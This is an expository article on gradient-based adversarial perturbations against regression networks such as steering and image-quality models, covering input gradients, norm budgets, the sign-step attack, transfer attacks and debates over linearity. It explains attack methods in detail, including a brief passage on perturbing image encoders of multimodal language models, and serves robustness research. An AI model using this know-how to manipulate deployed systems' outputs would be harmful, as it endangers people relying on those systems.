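# Gradient-based adversarial perturbations in regression networks

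## Regression networks and adversarial perturbations

A regression network is a neural network that outputs one or more continuous numbers instead of a class label. Many take images as input. A driving network turns a frame from a car's front camera into a steering angle. An image-quality network predicts the rating people would give a photograph. A depth network outputs an estimated distance for every pixel.

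An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that an attacker designs to make the output wrong. Singh, Rajput and Vishwakarma (2026), in *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?*, attacked five networks that score image quality. They used 150 underwater scenes, each with a raw photo and several enhanced versions that people had rated. Before the attack, the networks scored the raw photo above the version people liked best in 2% to 66% of scenes, depending on the network and the photo collection. After Singh and colleagues changed the raw photos' colour values by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, every network scored the raw photo above that version in all 150 scenes.

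### The input gradient

A network uses internal numbers called weights to compute a function f of an image x. During training, an algorithm calculates how quickly the prediction error would change as each weight changed. These rates make up the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. The algorithm uses this gradient to adjust the weights and leaves the training images unchanged.

An attacker holds the weights fixed and calculates how the output would change if each pixel value changed slightly. This gives the input gradient, ∇f(x), which is the vector of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each input value. In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied three steering networks with between 6 and 68 million weights, which took images of 128 by 128 pixels. With three colour values per pixel,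 the input gradient of such a network has 49,152 entries. A large positive entry marks a colour value that would raise the steering output if increased slightly. A network with several outputs has one gradient for each, and together they form the Jacobian matrix.

Some attacks use the gradient of the prediction error instead of the gradient of the output. For a network with a single output, the two gradients lie along the same line, because the image affects the error only through that output. If the error is (f(x) − y)², where y is the correct value, its gradient is 2(f(x) − y)∇f(x). This gradient is zero when the prediction is exactly right, even if the network is very sensitive to changes in the image at that point.

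Computing ∇f(x) requires access to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the target network's gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the term more broadly, as an attack in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. It says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the network's internals but may be able to submit images and read the outputs. Such an attacker can use a transfer attack, computing a perturbation on a source network they control and applying it to the target network. Deng and colleagues describe attackers who build the source network by querying the target and training a substitute on its outputs.

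### The size of a perturbation

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A budget of two brightness steps out of 255 is ε = 2/255, or about 0.008.

This budget limits one of three common measures of size. If δ is the perturbation, with one entry per colour value, then:

- the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, Σ|δᵢ|;
- the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²);
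- the L∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, max|δᵢ|.

Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm. Changing all 49,152 values of a small colour image by 2/255 gives an L∞ norm of 0.008, an L2 norm of 1.7 and an L1 norm of 386. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in all three norms, so the single change is far larger by the L∞ norm but far smaller by the L1 norm.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified the L∞ limit by the precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per value discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a network should not respond to changes below that precision. This argument depends on how digital images are captured and stored, and it covers only changes smaller than one step of 1/255, while many experiments use budgets of several steps.

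### Whether people notice

Most studies use a small norm as a proxy for invisibility. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had.

Sen and colleagues then tested the assumption on people. They showed participants a photo of a panda, a macaw or a cat and let them strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just notice it. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. If the L∞ norm matched human vision, people would notice every pattern at the same change per pixel value. But on the cat photo, the median viewer noticed a change to a block of 8 by 12 pixels at 35 brightness steps, and a change to a block of 101 by 101 pixels at only 12. Position also mattered, as the median viewer noticed a change to 288 red values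 around the cat's eyes at 37 steps, but needed 62 steps when the 288 red values were scattered at random. No other norm can explain this difference, since at equal strength the two patterns have the same size in every norm.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how common budgets compare with what people notice. One of the patterns was a gradient-sign perturbation, which moves every value up or down by the same amount, depending on the sign of its gradient entry. On the panda photo, the median viewer noticed it at an L1 size equivalent to about 4 brightness steps per colour value. That is between budgets of 2/255 and 8/255, the larger budget that Singh and colleagues used. The comparison is loose because Sen and colleagues took the pattern from a classifier, and because their viewers could flip back to the original photo, which makes a difference much easier to spot.

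A norm can also overstate how visible a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which people can hardly detect even though it greatly changes many pixel values.

Many studies therefore report a second measure. Singh and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure that is higher when the average change is smaller. Their attacked photos averaged 44.8 to 47.0 decibels at ε = 2/255 and 34.2 to 36.4 at 8/255. The 20 human raters in their study judged ordinary edits such as sharpening, not the attacked photos.

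Structural similarity (SSIM), another common choice, compares brightness, contrast and local pattern within small windows of the two images. Sen and colleagues found that SSIM did not match their viewers' judgements either. Different patterns became noticeable at clearly different SSIM values. A newer option is to measure how alike two images look with a trained network. The network outputs a continuous number, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations can often reverse its result as well.

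The most direct check is to ask people, though the answer depends on what they are asked. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes a test in which 598 online workers saw an original and an attacked image side by side for three seconds and picked the more realistic one. They picked the attacked image 47.6% of the time for one attack and 43.3% for another, where 50% would be expected if they could not tell the two apart. This shows that the attacked images looked natural, but viewers might have noticed the difference if they had been looking for it, as Sen and colleagues' participants were.

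### From classifiers to regression

Research on adversarial perturbations began with classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change, by the L2 norm, that would make an image classifier output a label of their choice. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On a small network for handwritten digits, perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel made the network misclassify every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Many of the perturbed images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on different data. NIST credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering a similar gradient method the same year.

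A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single gradient-sign step, now known as FGSM. With a budget of 0.007, it changed the label given to a photo by GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time. They argued that such perturbations work because neural networks behave almost linearly, an explanation that does not depend on the output being a label.

Regression received little attention until about 2018. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) worked out the attack on regression networks in theory but included experiments only on classifiers. Later that year, *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, by the same researchers, attacked networks that reconstruct images and networks that add colour to grey ones. It cites an earlier attack, from 2016, on autoencoders, which are networks that compress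 an image and rebuild it. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018) used tables of numbers instead of images, and attacked predictions of house prices, murder counts and the risk posed by software files. Studies of brain-signal and steering networks followed in 2019 and 2020. NIST's 2025 taxonomy still describes adversarial examples in terms of classification, as samples whose classification an attacker can change.

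### What counts as success

A classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. A perturbation can shift all the scores without changing the label, so an attack succeeds only if it pushes the image across a decision boundary, the surface where the highest-scoring class changes.

A regression network has no decision boundary. Balda and colleagues write that "there is no natural margin in regression tasks", so the attacker tries to shift the output as far as possible by finding the perturbation δ, with norm at most ε, that maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖. Any shift above zero is a success to some degree, and researchers have to decide how to score it.

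Many studies count an attack as successful only if it moves the network's output by at least a set amount. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020), a study of steering networks, calls this threshold θ. Deng and colleagues set theirs at 0.3, on a scale where steering angles run from −1 to 1. Their three networks had typical errors of 0.09 to 0.11 on ordinary images, so a successful attack had to move the output by about three times the usual error. A higher threshold gives a lower success rate for the same attacks, so success rates from two studies are hard to compare unless the thresholds match.

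Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on the starting point for measuring the shift in output. Deng and colleagues measure it from the network's original output, while *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which studies networks that read brain signals, measures it from the correct value. Under the second rule, if a network already overestimates by half the threshold, the attack needs to shift its output only half as far.

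Other studies use no threshold and report how much the average error grows. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an undefended network's root-mean-square error on tabular wine data rose from 0.75 to over 15 under attack. This measures the size of the effect, but the average doesn't distinguish between large errors on a few inputs and smaller errors on all of them. Singh and colleagues took a third approach, testing whether the attacked photo's score rose above a rival photo's. That fits the way people use quality scores, but the result depends on how far apart the two scores were before the attack.

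A threshold also gives the attacker an artificial boundary to aim for. The brain-signal study used this to adapt the well-known Carlini–Wagner attack to regression, replacing "the label changes" with "the output moves by at least t". Deng and colleagues later left out both Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, another well-known attack, on the grounds that they rely on features of classifiers and cannot be adapted to regression, a claim that was too strong for Carlini–Wagner.

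A classifier should give the same label to an image and to a slightly altered copy. In regression, Nguyen and Raff point out, the correct output usually changes with the input. If the road in the picture bends a little more, the steering angle should change a little. A network that gave the same output for every image would be immune to attack but useless. A regression network should therefore be somewhat sensitive to its input, and Nguyen and Raff designed a training penalty that allows this.

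This makes it harder to say when an output shift is an error. Attack studies generally assume that the correct answer stays the same under the perturbation, and Nguyen and Raff admit that this is "not absolutely true". How much this matters depends on the task. Changing each pixel by 2/255 does not move the road, so the correct steering angle stays the same. In a table about a house, the changed entries may describe a slightly different house with a different price. Image quality lies in between, because added noise can make a photo slightly worse. This strengthens the result of Singh and colleagues' experiment, since the attack raised the scores even though the noise may have made the photos worse.

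Researchers study why the output of these networks changes so much when no pixel changes by more than a few brightness steps, and when a perturbation made on one network will also affect another. Early evidence on the second question is mixed. In Deng and colleagues' tests, four of the five attacks succeeded about 98% of the time with full access to the steering network, but the average success rate fell to 4% without it. Singh and colleagues found a clearer effect between two quality networks. At a budget of 8/255, photos they had attacked through one network scored higher than the best enhancement on the other in 61% of scenes, compared with 33% before the attack.

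## How many small pixel changes add up to a large output change

Each entry of the input gradient gives the effect of a tiny change to one colour value. To predict the effect of changing all the values at once, researchers treat the network as a linear function near the image. The predicted shift in the output is then the sum of the small contributions from each change. An attacker who knows the gradient can choose the direction of every change so that all the contributions have the same sign.

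### The first-order approximation

For a function of one variable, the derivative predicts the effect of a small step d: f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)d. The version for an image x and a perturbation δ is

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ.

The dot product ∇f(x)·δ approximates the change in the output by multiplying each gradient entry by the change to the same colour value and adding up the products. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, write out the error of this approximation, which shrinks with the square of the perturbation. If the attacker halves every change, the predicted shift halves and the error falls to about a quarter. For small enough changes, the error is therefore negligible compared with the gradient term, unless that term is zero.

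Under an L∞ budget, every colour value may move by up to ε in either direction, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore maximise each product separately. Where the gradient entry is positive, the best change is +ε, and where it is negative, the best change is −ε. Either way the contribution is ε times the absolute size of the entry. The best perturbation is

δ = ε·sign(∇f(x)),

and the shift is about ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. To lower the output instead of raising it, the attacker reverses every sign.

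Suppose an image had only three values, with gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), and the budget were 0.01. The best perturbation would be (0.01, −0.01, 0.01). The contributions would be 0.005, 0.002 and 0.001, which add up to 0.008. This total equals the budget times the L1 norm of the gradient, 0.01 × 0.8.

This is the gradient-sign step that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for classifiers. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) states the result as a theorem about networks that score image quality: within an L∞ budget of ε, the largest possible change in the score is approximately ε‖∇f(x)‖₁. The proof consists of the two steps above, so the result is only as accurate as the linear approximation, which is exact only when f is linear.

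If the gradient is defined almost everywhere along the straight line from x to x + δ, the output shift exactly equals δ multiplied by the average gradient along that line. The linear approximation replaces this average with the gradient at x, so all of its error comes from changes in the gradient along the line.

### Other budgets and dual norms

An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to ε₂. Equal-sized changes to every colour value are no longer the best choice, because the same change shifts the output more when made to a sensitive value than to an insensitive one. The best perturbation points along the gradient, δ = ε₂∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂, and shifts the output by about ε₂‖∇f(x)‖₂.

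In the three-value example, the sign step has length 0.0173 and shifts the output by 0.008. A perturbation of the same length in the direction of the gradient shifts the output by 0.0095, but it changes the first value by 0.0158, which exceeds the L∞ budget of 0.01.

An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The attacker does best to change only the most sensitive value, which shifts the output by the budget times the largest absolute gradient entry.

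In all three cases the shift is the budget times some norm of the gradient, but the norm is not always the one that limits the perturbation. Mathematicians call the second norm the dual of the first. In the definition that Balda and colleagues use, the dual norm of a vector g is the largest value of a·g over all vectors a of size at most 1. In plain words, it is the most that a gradient can yield per unit of budget. The pairs are:

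- an L∞ budget goes with the L1 norm of the gradient;
- an L2 budget goes with the L2 norm;
- an L1 budget goes with the L∞ norm.

An L∞ budget allows every pixel value to change by the full budget, so every gradient entry contributes to the output shift. Because an L1 budget limits the total change across all pixel values, the largest possible shift depends only on the gradient entry with the largest magnitude.

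The same rule covers the norms in between. An Lp norm raises the absolute values of the entries to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. Its dual is the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For 1 < p < ∞, Balda and colleagues give the best perturbation in closed form. Each change has the sign of its gradient entry and a size proportional to |gᵢ|^(q−1). At q = 2 the changes are proportional to the gradient, and at q = 1 the exponent is zero, so they all have the same size. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) derive the same formula in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* and use it for each step of an iterated attack. For a network with several outputs, the Jacobian replaces the gradient and the best perturbation is harder to find.

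Budgets in different norms can be compared only after they are put on the same scale. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) multiply the L∞ budget by n^(1/p) to get the Lp budget, where n is the number of input values. This keeps the typical change per value the same. For the L2 norm the factor is √n, which makes the L2 budget equal to the length of a full sign step. An L2 attacker can therefore take that step too, so the best L2 perturbation moves a linear function at least as far as the sign step does.

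### A worked example

Take the steering networks of Deng and colleagues, with 49,152 input values and a success threshold of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. With a budget of 2/255, the linear account gives the gradient that a shift of 0.3 requires:

- ‖∇f(x)‖₁ = 0.3 ÷ (2/255) ≈ 38;
- average absolute entry = 38.25 ÷ 49,152 ≈ 0.00078.

An entry of 0.00078 means that changing one colour value from 0 to 1 would move the output by less than 0.001. Within the budget, the same value can move it by only about 0.000006, but 49,152 contributions of that size add up to about 0.3. Testing the network by altering one value at a time would miss this combined effect.

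The average brightness of an image provides a baseline for judging whether a norm of 38 is large. Each entry in the gradient of this average is 1/n, so the gradient's L1 norm is 1 for images of any size. Raising every pixel value by 2/255 therefore raises the average by 2/255. If the average is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the norm becomes 2. The network in the example is thus about 19 times as sensitive to its worst perturbation as the rescaled average is to a uniform brightening.

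Trained networks can be more sensitive than that. Liu and colleagues attacked four image-quality networks with a single gradient-sign step of ε = 0.005, a little over one brightness step. The root-mean-square change in the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 15.5 points for the most stable network and 48.1 for the least stable. Dividing these shifts by ε gives rough estimates of the gradient norms, from 31 to 96 times the full width of the scale. The same calculation gives 19 for the steering example.

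### Aligned changes and random noise

Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each colour value moves up or down by ε, the contributions have random signs and an average of zero. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about any noise with zero mean, since its expected dot product with a fixed vector is zero.

The sum in any one trial is rarely exactly zero, though. For independent contributions, the variances add up, so the typical size of the total is the square root of the sum of the squares. This gives a standard deviation of ε‖∇f(x)‖₂. If all n entries have the same absolute size m, then:

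- aligned changes give a shift of εmn;
- random changes give a typical shift of εm√n.

The aligned shift grows in proportion to n because every new value pushes the output in the same direction. The random shift grows only in proportion to √n because the pushes mostly cancel, as in a random walk, where 100 steps typically lead about 10 steps from the start.

In the worked example, √49,152 is about 222. If the entries are equal in magnitude, random signs give a typical shift of 0.3/222, or about 0.0014. The attack and the noise change every colour value by the same amount, so they have the same size in all three norms and differ only in their pattern of signs. Even a shift of 0.03, a tenth of the attack's effect, would be 22 standard deviations from the average for random noise, so it practically never happens. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues could fool a digit classifier with a small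 directed perturbation when larger random noise did nothing.

An attacker can shift the output with only some of the gradient's signs correct. If the gradient's entries are equal in magnitude and a share p of the signs is correct, the shift is 2p − 1 times the full one. With 60% of the signs correct, the shift is a fifth of the full one, or 0.06, which is below the threshold of 0.3 but still about 44 times the typical effect of random noise.

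The factor of 222 is an upper limit. In general, the advantage of alignment is the ratio ‖∇f(x)‖₁/‖∇f(x)‖₂, which lies between 1 and √n by an inequality that Hoffman and colleagues cite. The ratio is √n when every entry of the gradient has the same size. It is 1 when the output depends on a single value, because a random change to that value then affects the output as much as a deliberate one. If only 1% of the colour values in the example affected the output, all equally, the factor would be 22. If the gradient's entries followed a bell curve around zero, it would be about 177.

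Real gradients appear to be spread fairly evenly across pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained a range of classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photos, and found that the average L1 and L2 norms of the gradient were almost exactly proportional across these networks. They suggest that the gradient's entries behave like uncorrelated random numbers with equal variance, which would produce this result. They measured the gradient of the classification error rather than of a continuous prediction, so the result applies to regression only by analogy.

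### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations exist because neural networks behave too linearly, although a common guess before 2014 was that extreme non-linearity caused them. Their argument uses a linear function w·x with n weights of average size m. A sign step raises its output by εmn. The L∞ size of the step stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the change in the output can grow in proportion to n, so with enough inputs, imperceptible changes can add up to a large one. They compared this to "accidental steganography", the hiding of a message in an image, because a linear function responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger.

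Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that an attack designed for a linear function should also work on a neural network, because many networks are nearly linear. Many consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Designers favour these units because nearly linear networks are easier to train. They also tune older networks with S-shaped units to stay mostly in the steep middle part of the curve, which is close to a straight line.

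For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the sign step is exactly the worst perturbation within the L∞ budget. In one test, a logistic regression model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after a sign step with a budget of 0.25. This shows that a linear model can fail badly, but a change of a quarter of the brightness range is plainly visible.

### Why many inputs are not enough

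In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object to the argument because it doesn't compare the change in the output with the output itself. They argue that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, the original output w·x also grows with n. The ratio of the change to the original output then stays constant, so extra inputs give the attacker no advantage.

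To test this, they enlarged the images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation and added a little noise to both sets. They then trained a linear classifier on each set and followed the gradient until 99% of the digits were misclassified. This took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was almost the same, 0.16 in the small images and 0.155 in the large ones, although the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

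Tanay and Griffin also constructed a case in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image had 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker had to turn the right half grey, which anyone can see. They admit that this example is artificial, but it is still a counterexample to the claim that linearity and many inputs are enough to produce adversarial examples. The brightness meter is its counterpart in regression.

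Their ratio argument, however, assumes that the original output grows in proportion to n, which is true only if the weights line up with the image to some extent. If the weights have mixed signs unrelated to the image, most of the contributions to w·x cancel, and the original output grows only with √n, while the effect of an aligned perturbation still grows with n.

The correct output in regression doesn't grow with the number of pixels. A steering angle, for example, lies between −1 and 1 at any resolution, so an accurate network's output must stay near that range. As the number of inputs n grows, the network's gradient entries can shrink in proportion to 1/n, as they do in the brightness meter, or they can stay larger but have mixed signs, so that their effects mostly cancel on ordinary images. Both kinds of network can be accurate on such images, but the second is vulnerable because the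 sign step makes the effects add up instead of cancelling.

The effect of image size therefore depends on how quickly the entries shrink. The table shows how the worked example changes if the image grows from 128 by 128 to 256 by 256 pixels, which multiplies n by four.

| Size of each gradient entry | Aligned shift | Typical random shift |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.3 | 0.0014 |
| Larger image, entries unchanged | 1.2 | 0.0027 |
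| Larger image, entries halved (1/√n) | 0.6 | 0.0014 |
| Larger image, entries quartered (1/n) | 0.3 | 0.0007 |

Unchanged entries correspond to the original argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, and quartered entries to the enlarged digits of Tanay and Griffin. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend the middle case, pointing out that designers normally choose initial weights that shrink as 1/√n, which makes vulnerability grow with √n instead of n. In all three cases, the larger image doubles the advantage of aligned changes over random ones. Adding inputs therefore reliably increases the advantage of attacks over random noise, but whether it makes the attack itself stronger depends on the network.

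Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, also reject high dimension as the main cause, but for a different reason. In the classifiers they studied, many images had nearly equal scores for the two most likely classes, so a small perturbation could change which class ranked first. This explanation doesn't apply to regression, which has no classes to rank. A small perturbation can shift a continuous output by a large amount only if the gradient is large somewhere between the original image and the perturbed one.

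### Where the approximation fails

The next term in the approximation, ½δᵀHδ, accounts for curvature. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. The term's size is at most ½|λ|‖δ‖₂², where λ is the eigenvalue of H with the largest absolute value, roughly the curvature in the most curved direction. In the worked example, ‖δ‖₂² is about 3, so if λ were 0.2, curvature could contribute as much as the gradient does, but only if the perturbation pointed in the most curved direction. Doubling the perturbation budget doubles the gradient's contribution and quadruples the curvature's, so the linear approximation becomes less reliable as the budget grows.

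*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) uses the length of the gradient and the largest eigenvalue to measure how unstable a classifier's confidence is. For certain attacks, it reports more instability around attacked images than around ordinary ones. A gradient measured on the original image may therefore understate how sensitive the network becomes as the perturbation grows. Balda and colleagues note an extreme case in which the perturbation has no first-order effect, so any shift in the output comes from higher-order terms.

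**Changes of ReLU region.** A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of images into regions. Within each region, the same units are active and the network is exactly linear. As Roth and colleagues note, the first-order formula is therefore exact as long as the perturbed image stays in the same region as the original. When a unit switches on or off, the gradient jumps to a new value. If a perturbation crosses many regions, these jumps can make the output bend as much as a smooth curve does.

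**Saturated outputs.** Some regression networks pass their final value through a squashing function such as tanh, which keeps the output between −1 and 1. The linear prediction can then be too large or too small. If the value before tanh is 0 and the attack raises it by 2, the linear prediction is a rise of 2, but the output rises by only 0.96. If the value starts at 2, where the curve is nearly flat, and the attack lowers it by 2, the linear prediction is a fall of 0.14, but the output falls by 0.96, so the small gradient makes the network look safer than it is.

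Colour values must stay between 0 and 1, so an attack cannot lower a value of 0 or raise a value of 1, and the contribution from any such change is lost. With this clipping, the first-order prediction becomes the sum of |gᵢ|cᵢ, where cᵢ is the smaller of ε and the distance to the limit in the direction of the change. If a fifth of the values are at a limit, and the gradient signs there are as likely to point outwards as inwards, the attacker loses about a tenth of the shift. Clipping therefore reduces the effect somewhat in images with overexposed skies or black borders, but hardly changes it in photographs with few extreme values.

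### Comparing predicted and actual shifts

The most direct test of the linear account is to calculate the expected output shift from the gradient and compare it with the measured shift. Most such tests use classifiers, but they are still relevant to regression networks because class scores are continuous.

Cubuk and colleagues tracked these scores while moving an image of a handwritten digit along its gradient. For small steps, the scores agreed closely with the straight lines that the gradient predicted. The researchers then compared the predicted step size needed to change the label with the actual step size for every digit in the test set. The two nearly matched for digits whose label a small step could change, and matched less closely for the others.

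Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the scores of a maxout network, which is built from units that output the largest of several linear functions. They describe the scores as conspicuously piecewise linear as ε varies. Any maxout network is piecewise linear along any line, so it is more informative that the wrong answers remained stable over a wide range of ε. This would be surprising if the scores zigzagged from one tiny region to the next.

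Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the account indirectly. They trained classifiers with the same structure by several methods, then ran an iterated attack with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. This attack recalculates the gradient after every step, so it can exploit changes in the gradient that a linear prediction leaves out. Even so, the average gradient norm alone almost determined how often the attack succeeded, regardless of the training method. They concluded that vulnerability at this budget is mostly a first-order effect.

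Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, reported evidence against the linear explanation. Their algorithm finds every point at which a straight line between two images enters a new linear region of the network. They reasoned that if the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its gradient-sign perturbation would lie in the same region, but they found many regions between the two. In one group of normally trained networks, the gradient-sign line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction.

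Sotoudeh and Thakur reasoned that the linear explanation could still roughly hold across regions if the gradient stayed nearly the same, so they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path to the perturbed image. The average difference was more than 250%, which they believe refutes the assumption behind that explanation.

Their result rules out the strict version, but it doesn't show that the predicted shifts are wrong by 250%. The shift depends on the sum of the gradient entries, each multiplied by the change in its input value, and random differences between gradients largely cancel in that sum. If the gradient of a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, had entries of equal size, adding a random vector 2.5 times as long as the gradient would typically change the shift from a sign step by only about 5%. Real changes in the gradient are unlikely to be fully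 random, because the attacker chose the signs that fit the first region best, and some of that fit is lost in the next region. The true error should therefore be larger than 5%, but we can't tell how large from the difference between the gradients.

Another result from the same paper suggests that the number of regions overstates how much the network bends. On lines from a black image to a CIFAR-10 photo, Sotoudeh and Thakur counted between about 2,600 and 14,000 regions on average, depending on the network. Sampling the gradient at 92 to 223 evenly spaced points was typically enough to estimate the average gradient along the line, which determines the exact output shift, to within 5% of its exact value, so most of the individual region crossings made little difference. The sampling result excludes cases that needed more than 1,000 samples.

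Training also affects how linear a network is. Sotoudeh and Thakur, like Roth and colleagues, found that classifiers trained to resist attacks are more linear around the images than ordinary classifiers. A straight-line prediction should therefore be most accurate for the networks that are hardest to attack.

*Semantic Router* (2025) tested the first-order approximation on more recent systems, the image encoders of language models that accept pictures. An encoder outputs a long list of continuous numbers, so it is closer to a regression network than a classifier is. The study added an ordinary image to an adversarial perturbation at increasing strength and compared the encoder's output with the first-order prediction. At a strength of 2, the error was 0.16 and the similarity between the predicted and actual outputs was 0.97. For larger steps, the similarity fell to 0.64, where the prediction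 still roughly matched the direction of the change but not its size. Because the steps followed the added image instead of the gradient, these results show how linear the encoder is in general, but not how accurate the prediction is for an attack.

Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence for regression networks. They trained an image-quality network with a penalty on the L1 norm of its gradient. To estimate this norm, they moved each pixel by h in the direction of the gradient's sign and divided the resulting change in score by h. This estimate is accurate only if the network is nearly linear over the step. Without the penalty, a gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.005 changed the scores by 32.8 points. With the penalty, the change was 7.4 points for h = 0.001, 19.1 for h = 0.01, and 28.8 for h = 0.1, which is about 25 brightness steps.

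Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker protection at large h to the failure of the linear approximation. The figures fit that explanation up to h = 0.1. At h = 1, however, the change in scores fell again, to 18.8 points, even though the attack disturbed the ranking of the images more than at any other step size. The choice of h also affects how strongly the penalty acts during training, so the experiment can't show exactly where the network stops being nearly linear. It does suggest the gradient is a much better guide at a budget of one or two brightness steps than at 25.

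## Why networks have large input gradients

The linear formula gives the effect of a large input gradient but doesn't explain why a network has one. Researchers have looked for the cause in the initial weights, the number of weights, noise in the training labels and the images themselves. Most of the theorems are about real-valued outputs, so they apply to regression, but most of the experiments use classifiers.

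### Image size and initial weights

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers. Designers often choose them using He initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. This keeps signals from shrinking or growing too much through many layers.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the rule also determines the size of the input gradient. The derivative of the output with respect to one pixel value is a sum over all the paths through the network from that value to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU along the way is off. Take a fully connected network with n input values and two hidden layers of widths h₁ and h₂:

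- h₁h₂ paths lead from each input value to the output;
- the product of the three weights on a path has variance (2/n)(2/h₁)(2/h₂);
- each ReLU is on half the time, so a path through two of them is open a quarter of the time.

Multiplying these together gives a variance of 2/n for each gradient entry. The layer widths cancel, and would still cancel if the network had more layers. The typical entry therefore shrinks as 1/√n, so the L2 norm of the gradient stays the same at every image size, and the L1 norm grows as √n.

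For the steering example with 49,152 input values, the input gradient's L2 norm would be about 1.4. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, its L1 norm would be about 250, and a gradient-sign step of 2/255 would move the output by about 2. The network's output for an image with mid-range pixel values would typically have a magnitude of only about 0.7, so the network is highly vulnerable even before training.

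The proof assumes that the weights have a mean of zero, that weights in different layers are independent, and that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. It covers convolutional networks but not residual networks, which have shortcut connections that skip layers. Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean, reduces the gradient. Smaller initial weights would also reduce it, but the signal would fade and a deep network would not train.

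Training breaks these assumptions, so experiments are needed to check whether the growth persists after training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photos from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, then trained classifiers with the same number of weights at each size. On held-out photos, the L1 norm of the error gradient still grew in proportion to √n, while accuracy was the same at every size.

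This growth with image size was avoidable. Copying pixels adds no information, and a network that first averaged the copies would have an input gradient with the same L1 norm at every size. Training on attacked images moved the classifiers towards that solution. It weakened the dependence on image size and removed it at about the strength where accuracy began to fall.

Tanay and Griffin found no such growth when they enlarged handwritten digits, but they used a linear classifier. The difference may arise because a linear model trained to keep its weights small spreads them evenly over copies of a pixel, whereas a deep network may keep more of its initial randomness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly suggest that networks tend to return to their initial behaviour away from the training data. They found that during training, the error gradient shrank on the training photos but grew on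 the test photos, and the gap widened with √n. But the gradient of the error vanishes wherever the network fits the label perfectly, so some of the gap may reflect a better fit on the training photos rather than a flatter output.

### Random two-layer networks

A large gradient at one image doesn't guarantee a large output shift, because the gradient could change along the way. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that in such networks it hardly changes at all. Their network has one real-valued output:

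f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aⱼψ(wⱼ·x).

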